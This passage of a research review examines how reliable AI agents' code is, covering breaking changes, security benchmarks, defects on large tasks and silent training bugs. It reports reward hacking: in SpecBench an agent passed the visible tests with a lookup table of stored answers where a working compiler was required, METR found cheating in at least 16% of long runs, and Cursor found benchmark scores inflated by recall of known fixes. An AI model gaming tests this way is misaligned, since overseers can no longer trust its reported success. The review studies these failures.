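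Breaking changes are edits that can stop other people's programs from working, such as renaming a function that those programs call. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for them with a tool they wrote, which compares the structure of Python code before and after an edit and checks for 17 patterns. It flagged 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human ones, where a patch is one commit's edits to one file. By pull request, the rates were 11.3% for agents and 21.18% for humans. Agents did better on new features and bug fixes and worse on everything else.

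| Kind of task | Agent patches with a breaking change | Human patches with a breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The overall human rate is so close to the rate for new features that features must account for at least 85% of the human patches. Human pull requests in the sample also averaged 36 patches, against about five for agents, so a few very large human projects may have strongly influenced the result. A breaking change is not always a mistake, because a maintainer may remove an outdated function on purpose. A breaking change is more likely to be a mistake in refactoring, which is meant to reorganize code without changing what it does, and agents did worse than humans on refactoring. The refactoring rates are therefore more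 relevant than the overall rates to a laboratory that has agents tidy up old training code.

Developers also changed agent code at a lower rate than human code in one study, whereas they might have had to rewrite it sooner if it were careless. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until somebody changed them or 2025 ended. By then developers had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines, with each pull request given equal weight. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment, the rate at which developers changed still-unchanged lines was 17% lower for agent code than for human code in the same repository.

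The result depends heavily on the weighting. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction. There was also no difference in the first two weeks after merging. The gap appeared later, when some lines may have survived because nobody was using or checking them. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of this in the commits that eventually changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of those commits for agent code and 32.5% for human code, a difference too small to interpret.

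Studies of code survival disagree. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Popescu and others of about 110,000 pull requests, in which projects kept agent code less often than human code and changed it more.

### Why the results differ

Kraishan, Rahman's group, Ferdous's group and Mazloomzadeh's group all used the AIDev dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent samples. Codex wrote most of the agent pull requests in AIDev, which come from public projects and date from December 2024 to the end of July 2025. Current agents are considerably stronger, and code inside an AI laboratory differs from code in public projects.

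The agents may also have had easier work. Documentation, dependency updates and testing were among their most common tasks in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data. Rahman and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing agent and human code within the same repository and the same kind of task, and agent lines still lasted longer (hazard ratio 0.87). But a "bug fix" can be a one-line correction or a week of investigation, and developers who know an agent's limits will give it the easier fixes.

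Human review changes the comparison even more. At the time of Kraishan's snapshot, maintainers had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of those by humans, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Studies of merged code leave out the pull requests that maintainers rejected. Reviewers also repair some of what they accept. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Peralta and others in which 15.4% of merged agent pull requests had needed reviewer feedback or edits. Studies of merged code therefore estimate the product of two terms from the first section, *d* (defects per thousand lines) and *e* (the share that escapes review and testing), rather than *d* alone. A laboratory that merged agent code with less human review could not expect the same results.

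Comparisons of AI and human code can also mislabel who wrote it. Many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so their work ends up in the human group. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot, but a search for its bot account would have found only 3.3% of them. They also found Cursor's settings file in 28,909 projects but no commits that carried Cursor's name. The agent group also includes human work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and judged that the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%. Humans had made some of them in 22% and all of them in 6%, and the rest were unclear.

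Mislabelling shrinks whatever difference exists. Let *a* be the defect rate of AI code and *p* the rate of code by people. If a share *x* of the agent group is really human work and a share *y* of the human group is really AI work, then

measured difference = (1 − *x* − *y*) × (*a* − *p*)

If *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.3, the measured difference would be half the true difference. This underestimate could hide an advantage for AI code as easily as a disadvantage.

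Finally, the outcome measures are more likely to capture defects that people notice quickly. Ninety days is enough to catch a change that crashes a website, but the averaging function that skips one score could go unnoticed for much longer. Searching commit messages for keywords also introduces errors. Rahman and colleagues describe a search for "auth", meant to find security work, that also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents often add to their commits. The mistake raised the apparent share of testing and security work among changes to agent code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

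The studies of merged code make it unlikely that agent code in 2025, after review, had several times as many known defects as human code. They cannot establish that it had fewer, and they provide very little evidence about silent bugs.

### Tasks that invite a vulnerability

Security researchers have instead mostly tested models on tasks where it is easy to introduce a vulnerability. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues did this with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code. According to Kraishan, roughly 40% of its completions in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues did not measure the rate for AI-generated code in general, but later papers sometimes omit that the scenarios were security-relevant. Gao and colleagues cite the result as about 40% of "the generated code", and Ferdous and colleagues as up to 40% of AI-generated code in general.

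The FormAI dataset of 2023 was closer to a sample of general programming. It contains 112,000 small C programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for a variety of purposes, and a verification tool found vulnerabilities in 51% of them. That figure would not carry over to Python, because C programmers have to manage memory by hand, which makes vulnerabilities easier to introduce.

Newer tests check whether code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that does nothing would pass a test of security alone. *BaxBench* (2025) has 28 scenarios and 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application. It first checks that the application works and then attacks it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports recent runs in which a model given no reminder about security produced 26 working applications in 28 attempts, 17 of which also counted as secure. With a reminder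 written to match the attacks, 23 of 27 working applications counted as secure. These samples are small, and the counts for the run without a reminder imply that at least three of the 17 passed only because the attacks on them were inconclusive.

Agents did much worse on SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested 12 combinations of agent software and model on it. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

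*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one, sometimes a function and sometimes much more, to make 450 tasks in seven languages. Each agent had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention security. Tests hidden from the agent then checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack on the running program. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, although Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its attempts. The figures imply that about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions had a vulnerability.

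In one task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of settings files. Kimi-K3 wrote the code, tested it, found a problem with corrupt archives and fixed it. Its solution passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the files with a standard loader that executes certain commands inside them, so an attacker could upload a file that makes the server create objects of the attacker's choice. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same loader and passed the security tests.

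The agents' success depended on the type of weakness. They avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts, since careful programmers check the length of an array anyway. They almost never prevented information exposure (0.7%), which requires the code to withhold data that the instructions never described as private. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a by-product of writing it well, without anticipating how people will use and attack it. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, the success rate of GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The success rate for information exposure remained among the lowest, so the reminder helped mostly with weaknesses the models could already avoid.

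These numbers are not evidence that agents are worse than people. The SusVibes tasks and Wu's tasks all come from cases where the original developers had written vulnerable code, so those developers would score zero on both. Wu's group also preferred vulnerabilities whose fixes had changed many files and lines. A fair comparison would need new programmers to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, without knowing that their code's security was being tested.

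Public code raises another difficulty because a model may have seen it in training. Experts who inspected 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model can also cheat by recalling the published fix. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, the security company Endor Labs excludes from its scores the tasks where this is possible and uses them to detect such recall. Fable 5.1 leads the company's ranking for both function and security.

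### Vulnerabilities in ordinary changes

Rates from real projects are far lower, mostly because few everyday changes involve a security decision. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written into the code. He found at least one pattern in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Agents were less likely than humans to leave passwords in the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and to use `eval` or similar commands (0.2% against 0.8%).

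Claude Code was the exception, with a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests. That is only about 23 pull requests, and their median length was 495 lines, nearly ten times the human median. Per line, the differences between all the agents and the humans were negligible. CodeRabbit, by contrast, had reported up to 2.74 times as many security issues in AI pull requests as in human ones, with improper password handling among the most prominent. The two analyses used different samples and definitions of an issue, and neither confirmed that an attacker could exploit the issues it counted.

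*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) covers agent pull requests that nobody commented on. Depending on the agent, 93% to 100% of these pull requests left the number of known vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. A pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another would count as leaving the number unchanged. Whether maintainers accepted a pull request did not depend on its effect on security, which suggests that they were not checking for it.

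Agents make security mistakes even in code submissions that deal with security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related submissions, drawn from more than 33,000 by agents. The same few weaknesses kept recurring: search patterns so inefficient that they could slow a program badly, code that let user input run as a command, and code that let a specially written file name reach outside its folder. The study does not provide a human rate for comparison.

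The high rates on chosen tasks are compatible with the low rates in ordinary code. If one change in twenty posed a problem like those in Wu's tasks, and agents got 72% of these wrong, then 3.6% of all changes would contain a vulnerability. One in twenty is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real proportion for an AI laboratory's code. It would be well above average for a model server that handles requests from millions of users, and near zero for a script that draws a chart.

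Kraishan's low figures also leave out the kind of flaw on which agents did worst in the tests. A pattern search can find a password or an `eval` command because the offending text is in the code. It cannot find a missing check on who may read a file, because there is no text to match, and the agents in Wu's tests almost never added such checks on their own.

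## Do AI coding agents make more errors on larger tasks?

Coding agents fail more often on larger and harder tasks, but nobody has established that they make more mistakes per line on those tasks. Most of the pull requests in the previous section were small, but an agent can now write a whole program before anyone looks at the code.

Failures would become more common on larger tasks even if the quality of the code stayed the same. Suppose that *d* defects per thousand lines survive testing and that they fall at random. The chance that a program of *L* thousand lines has none is then about

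*P* = e^(−*dL*)

If *d* is 0.1, a program of 1,000 lines has a 90% chance of having no defects. The chance falls to 37% at 10,000 lines and below 1% at 50,000. A study would have to find a steeper decline than this to show that agents write worse code on large tasks. The studies so far measure whether code passes tests instead of counting defects per line.

### Whole programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a parser for JSON, a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the benchmark's reference version), and the largest was an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run as it worked. The researchers then ran held-out tests, which were hidden from the agent.

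The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in one query, which the specification also requires. The main measurement is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was mostly the share of held-out tests they failed. In the worst runs at each size, the gap grew steeply with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length (28 in the paper's abstract). The average gap also rose, but Zhao and colleagues do not give a slope for it. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over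 25,000.

Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). The long programs, which include compilers and a kernel, also cover different subjects than the short ones do, so some of the rise may come from harder subjects. Small test sets stretch the upper range further. The 30,000-line SQL database has only 11 held-out tests, so each extra failure adds nine points to its gap. There is no human score for comparison, because the reference programs pass every test by design.

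Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the intended task. The term implies intent, but they found few deliberate exploits when they sorted the finished programs by type of failure. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation, in which the agent writes each feature as a separate piece that passes its own tests, but the pieces do not share the information they need.

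One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could group rows and join a table of employees to a table of departments, but it could not group the joined rows by department because the grouping code did not recognize columns that came from the join. Human programmers make the same kind of mistake when connecting modules.

The most extreme exploit involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it had the higher visible score. The genuine compiler failed most of the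 held-out tests even though its two scores were only 10 points apart, so a small gap between visible and held-out scores doesn't prove that code is good.

Showing agents more thorough tests had mixed effects. When agents could see tests that combined features, the SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. The gaps for several other programs hardly changed, perhaps because the agents found the combinations too difficult even when they knew about them.

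The researchers also tested a much larger C compiler, with 186,000 lines, that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task. Almost all its failures were cases where it accepted invalid programs, because the developers' test programs were all valid.

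That comparison favors the supervised compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same collection that its developers had used, and it passes that entire collection. Without those 150, its held-out score would be about 66% and its gap about 31 points. The compiler still did much better than the typical unsupervised agent, even though it is far longer than the 50,000-line reference version. A long program therefore need not have a large gap if people supervise the work and test it heavily.

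An earlier study by the same group, printed as an appendix to the paper, looked at longer efforts rather than larger programs. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs that do calculations on AI chips. The success rate for making kernels run faster in isolation exceeded the success rate for speeding up model training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. A kernel that fails to speed up training can still compute the right answer, so not all of these failures are defects. But the wider gap after 100 steps suggests that the longer an agent works to improve a score, the further its work drifts from what the score was meant to measure.

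### Defects that surface later

A code change can meet every stated requirement and still contain a defect. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether agents avoid such defects. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, consists of 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the second pull request fixed a defect that the first had introduced, with a median of 88 days between them. The researchers found most of the pairs with the SZZ algorithm and used language models to filter out wrong matches.

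The agent starts from the project as it was before the first pull request, with a description of the requested change that gives no hint of the later defect. One set of tests checks whether the change works, and another checks whether it has the defect. On average, eleven models resolved 60.7% of the original tasks, but resolved the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%.

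In one task, the agent had to change the order in which a library checks a list of fields and passes it to a user-supplied function. The new order made the library read the function's output twice. Users often supplied a generator, which in Python produces its values only once, so the second read returned nothing. All eleven models missed this problem, which the original developers later fixed with a single line.

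Patel's group also published each model's results by the difficulty of the original task. The averages of these results across the eleven models are the clearest available evidence on whether harder tasks lead to more hidden defects.

| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks | Original task resolved | Resolved without the later defect | Share of working solutions without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
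| Under 15 minutes | 47 | 73% | 21% | 29% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 77 | 62% | 20% | 32% |
| Over an hour | 88 | 53% | 7% | 14% |

Working solutions to tasks of more than an hour were about half as likely to avoid the later defect as those to shorter tasks. The share of Opus 5's working solutions that avoided it also fell, from 45% on the easiest tasks to 21% on the hardest. However, a language model estimated the task times, and the harder tasks may have led to defects that were harder to foresee. Time is also only a rough measure of task size.

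The agents could usually repair these defects once they knew about them. When five of the models were given the faulty code and a description of the defect, they fixed it in 91.2% of cases. The same five had scored 19.9% when they had to foresee the defect. Part of this gap arises because scoring in the earlier test also required completing the original task, which the models did about 75% of the time. But only about 27% of their working solutions avoided the defect, so the difficulty was mainly in noticing it.

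Patel and colleagues then tested two kinds of extra instruction on three models: a proactive prompt to look for cases that the description left out, and a review instruction to inspect and repair the finished work. The table gives the share of tasks resolved without the later defect, with the share of original tasks resolved in brackets.

| Model | No extra instruction | Proactive prompt | Review | Both |
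|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% (84%) | 32% (83%) | 24% (70%) | 33% (70%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% (78%) | 33% (75%) | 36% (68%) | 36% (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% (60%) | 14% (45%) | 18% (57%) | 14% (42%) |

The proactive prompt helped the two stronger models with little downside but made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. Review raised the share of working solutions that avoided the later defect for all three models, although the paper's introduction states that it did not help. For Opus 5, the share rose from under a third to about half. But review also caused new failures in the original task, leaving Opus 5 with fewer working solutions. A laboratory with good tests for the original request could catch many of those failures and go back to the earlier version.

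Like the security tests in the previous section, Foresight-SWE contains only cases where a human change had the defect. The original developers would therefore score zero, so the results do not show that agents are worse than people. The benchmark also leaves out tasks where the human developer avoided a defect that an agent would have introduced.

The agents were also worse at foreseeing silent bugs, which cause no error message. They completed the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of these cases, compared with 18.5% of cases where the defect caused an error message. Silent bugs made up 129 of the 212 defects.

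### Building on code by other agents

A large project consists of many changes, each building on earlier ones. Where AI writes most of the code, agents will increasingly extend code that other agents wrote. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agent-written code is harder to change. Shaswat Patel was a lead author of both studies.

The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four public benchmarks and deleted the contents of the functions each task involved. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted the benchmark's original task starting both from the human code and from the agent's replacement. Any consistent difference in success should therefore come from who wrote the starting code.

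In the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), the success rate was lower on agent code in 12, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The largest rise was 6.2 points, which was only one extra success in a set of 16 tasks.

The effect seems to be greater for larger changes. On SWE-bench Verified, where the follow-up change touches 1.2 files on average, building on agent code lowered success by an average of 3.8 points across the four models. On SWE-bench Pro, where it touches 5.2 files, the average drop was 6.7 points. But OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some of them because the tests check for details that aren't in the instructions. The original developers wrote those tests to fit their own code, so an agent that starts from human code has a better chance of passing them. Some of the drop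 may therefore come from a mismatch with the tests rather than from worse code.

Standard measures of complexity did not explain why agent code was harder to build on. The clearest sign in the code was that the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human version. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version substitutes an empty value and continues. When only one of the two starting points led to success, such a difference multiplied the odds that it was the human one by 1.83. A language model examined the failures and linked about a fifth of them directly to this difference, so most remain unexplained.

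Patel and colleagues expect these problems to build up over many changes, but they tested only two changes in a row. The models they tested, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are also well behind current ones.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

In the formula at the start of this section, the chance of a flawless program depends only on the product *dL*. If a new model leaves a tenth as many defects per line but writes a program ten times as long, that chance stays the same. Developers tend to give stronger models longer jobs, so the failure rate per job can stay level while the models improve.

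SpecBench offers some evidence that better models help. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, mostly because they passed more of the held-out tests. But Claude Code running Opus 4.6 still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. The models tested are several releases old, and nobody has published results for current models on the same 30 programs.

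Success rates on long tasks can also be too high because agents cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as when rewriting an existing program, but were significantly weaker on work that needed strategic judgment. In at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

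At that rate, a measured success rate of 50% would mean an actual success rate of at most 42%. Cheating is different from accidental error, but it hides how often agents fail at long tasks. METR's figure comes from difficult evaluation tasks, so the rate in a laboratory's daily work could be higher or lower.

Stronger models do not necessarily cheat less. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, compared standard benchmark runs with stricter ones to separate coding ability from access to known fixes. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter conditions. Cursor found cheating far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor's own model had the largest gap between the two kinds of run on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the analysis more credible, because the result is awkward for the company.

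FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, a higher standard than passing tests. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Version 1.1 grades each change with held-out tests and a checklist from the maintainers that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

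Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark Cognition released in October. This was the highest score in Anthropic's comparison, but the model still fell well short of what maintainers would accept on hard tasks. The remaining 50.9% is not a defect rate, because a change can lose marks for poor style as well as for wrong results.

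## Why do bugs in machine learning code go unnoticed?

Bugs in machine learning code often go unnoticed because a program can train a model wrongly and still produce one that works. The model may be a little worse than it should be, or different, and nobody has a correct version to compare it with. Coding agents rarely foresaw these bugs in the Foresight-SWE tests, but most of the evidence on how such bugs arise comes from code that people wrote.

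### Testing without a right answer

An ordinary test runs a piece of code and compares the output with an answer the programmer already knows. A test of the averaging function from the first section would give it the scores 1, 0, 1, 1 and check that it returns 0.75. When a laboratory trains a new model, nobody knows in advance what score it should get. If the model scores 71% on a benchmark, nobody can tell whether correct code would have produced 71% or 74%.

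Comparing the result with an earlier run helps only if the bug has a larger effect than chance. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same code end with slightly different scores. Suppose that the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of *σ* and that a bug lowers the score by *δ*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

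*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*²

runs with the bug and the same number without it. If *σ* and *δ* are both half a point, that means 16 runs of each kind. A team can afford this for a small model, but it may train its largest model only once.

Tests can check some parts of the code. For example, a calculation should give nearly the same result on an ordinary processor (CPU) as on a graphics chip (GPU). In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted silent bugs into nine types. They judged that only one type, wrong gradients, has a test that works for any function, while three have partial tests and five need a test written for each case.

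The group then built a tool that uses language models to write such tests, and found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. About 74% of them had been there for more than three years, and 96% would have passed a comparison between CPU and GPU results. The researchers designed the tool to find bugs that other methods miss, so these percentages do not describe silent bugs in general. But the age of these bugs shows that heavy use does not reliably expose silent bugs.

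### How training hides errors

Training can hide a bug because it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, even when the surrounding code is wrong. Suppose a model predicts the price of a parcel as *w* times its weight, and the true price is $3 per kilogram. A bug halves every weight before the model receives it. Training then sets *w* to 6 instead of 3, and the predictions are correct. An evaluation that loads its data with the same faulty code shows no error. The error appears only when another program gives the model the correct parcel weights, which doubles every predicted price.

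Real models seldom compensate this neatly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent faults in the GPUs that trained small language models, and most runs survived. Among runs of GPT-2 Medium in FP16, a 16-bit number format, 13.8% finished without crashing but with a perplexity (a measure calculated from the loss) more than 1% away from normal. Runs in two other formats, BF16 and FP8, crashed more often (26.9% and 41.9% of the time) and were less likely to produce a worse model without crashing. These percentages do not apply to bugs in code, which would repeat the same mistake on every chip, but the experiment does support the general point that training can tolerate a good deal of wrong arithmetic.

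Developers can also hide a bug by unknowingly working around it. PyTorch computes gradients, the numbers that determine how to change a model's parameters, and adds each new gradient to the previous ones unless the program calls `zero_grad()` to reset them. *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, by Hong, Sun and colleagues, describes how a developer might forget this call, get poor results and respond by improving the data. When the results get better, the developer concludes that the data had been the problem.

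Developers have little reason to look for a bug if the results are acceptable from the start. One developer surveyed for *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) wrote of a wrongly set parameter, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

### The gradient accumulation bug

A bug publicised in October 2024 had been giving many language models the wrong training signal for years. It affected gradient accumulation, a way to save memory. When a batch of text is too large for a chip's memory, the program splits it into smaller batches, calculates a gradient for each, and adds the gradients up before changing the parameters. The result should be the same as if the program had processed the whole batch at once.

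Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The total loss is 40 + 180 = 220, so the average over all 100 tokens is 2.2. The faulty code would average the two means and get 3.0. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty code gives each token in the short batch 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, which is five times the correct weight, and each token in the long batch 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180, which is just over half of it. The model therefore learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

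In general, if small batch *i* has a total loss of *L*ᵢ over *m*ᵢ tokens, and there are *G* small batches,

correct loss = Σ*L*ᵢ / Σ*m*ᵢ

faulty loss = (1/*G*) Σ(*L*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The two agree when every batch has the same number of tokens. They also agree when every batch has the same mean loss, but the gradient can still be wrong in that case because the tokens have the wrong weights.

In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with noticing the bug in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who work on the language model training program Unsloth, reproduced it by splitting a batch of 16 texts in different ways, from one batch of 16 to 16 batches of one. The loss should have been the same each time, but it was higher with more splits. A popular explanation was rounding error, although other researchers had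 seen the same effect with more precise numbers. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was the cause.

The error was in a default loss function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the company's own training program and many others relied on that function. The main fix was a short change that adds up the losses before dividing by the total number of tokens. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) describes the Unsloth report as showing that most training frameworks had critical problems of this kind. Training on several chips can cause the same error even without gradient accumulation, if each chip averages its own batch before the program combines the results.

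Daniel and Michael probably overstated the bug's effect when they wrote that it harmed everyone's training runs. Developers often cut pretraining text into blocks of equal length, and the two formulas then give the same answer. The error matters more in later training on questions and answers of very different lengths. Their proof that the faulty loss is always too high also assumes that every text has the same total loss, which means that short texts have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 2.0 and the 90 tokens had 4.0, the faulty average would still be 3.0, below the correct average of 3.8.

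Faulty runs produced measurably different models. Their parameters were a distance of up to 0.0286 from those of a full-batch run, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone. This distance does not show whether the models gave worse answers. Nobody knows how much better the affected models would have been without the bug, because finding out would require training them again.

People noticed the bug because two settings that should have given the same loss gave different losses. Anyone who used only one of those settings would have seen the loss fall as usual.

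### Six kinds of silent bug

Data leakage occurs when information from a test gets into the training data. Suppose a fifth of the test questions are also in the training data, and a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it hasn't seen and all of those it has. It will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68% instead of 60%. A leak raises the score, so the team has little reason to look for a bug.

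Wrong masks and labels give the model the wrong thing to learn. A mask marks the parts of the input that a calculation should skip, such as padding added to make texts the same length, and a label is the correct answer for one example. *torchtest2* (2026) mentions a program that shuffled its inputs and labels independently, so each input got the label of another input. If this happened to a dataset in which 90% of the medical scans were healthy, a model could learn nothing from the scans and still be right 90% of the time by always answering "healthy".

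Random-seed errors make experiments hard to repeat or compare. A program generates all its random choices from a number called a seed, so the same seed should produce the same choices. PyTorch's compiler rewrites a model's code to make it faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* that the compiler could delete the command that sets the seed, treating it as dead code because it produces no output of its own. A researcher who thought two runs had the same seed could then mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

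Limited numerical precision can cause errors even when the code's logic is correct. BF16, a 16-bit number format, keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a program that adds up a thousand ones in this format gets 256. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for users, and attributed 19.4% of them to numerical precision with no logical defect.

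Synchronisation errors occur when chips that should hold the same numbers end up holding different ones. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, describe one from 2022, when Hugging Face was training the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. Most layers were divided among the GPUs, but some small ones were copied to each GPU and should have stayed identical. A bug in the DeepSpeed library meant that, for these layers, a step that limits the size of gradients worked on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged.

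The loss and accuracy that developers usually monitor looked normal, and the developers discovered the problem after 10 days while investigating a different error. Otherwise, it would have surfaced when they merged the copies into a finished model. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the error in a small model and found that merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

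Compiler bugs change what a correct program does. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model that steps through a stored list should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler had reused an old version of the calculation after the model's internal counter had advanced. The original code had no mistake, so the programmer could not have found the bug by reading it. A test that ran the model only once, as most automatic tests of compilers do, would have passed.

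These categories overlap, as the deleted seed command shows, and most of the examples lie outside the model. *torchtest2* found that six of nine reproduced silent bugs were in places that a test of the model could not reach, such as the training loop. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced 32% of 88 silent training errors to users' own code, 32% to frameworks, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware or drivers and 8% to compilers. Most of the code in a laboratory's training pipeline is also outside the model.

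### How many bugs are silent

Two studies counted bugs of every kind in software for large language models. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 in Transformers and vLLM. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which divide the work of training or running a model among many chips. The table compares these two studies with the studies of Keras (part of the TensorFlow library), of programs written with PyTorch and of the PyTorch compiler.

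| Study | Sample | Silent bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras | 77 (7%) |
| Hong and colleagues | 14,523 posts on the PyTorch forum | 365 (3%) |
| Li and colleagues | 296 high-priority bug reports about PyTorch | 57, all in the compiler (19%) |
| Jiang, Zhang and colleagues | 313 bug fixes in Transformers and vLLM | 120 (38%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 308 fixed bugs in three distributed frameworks | One of the three most common symptoms |

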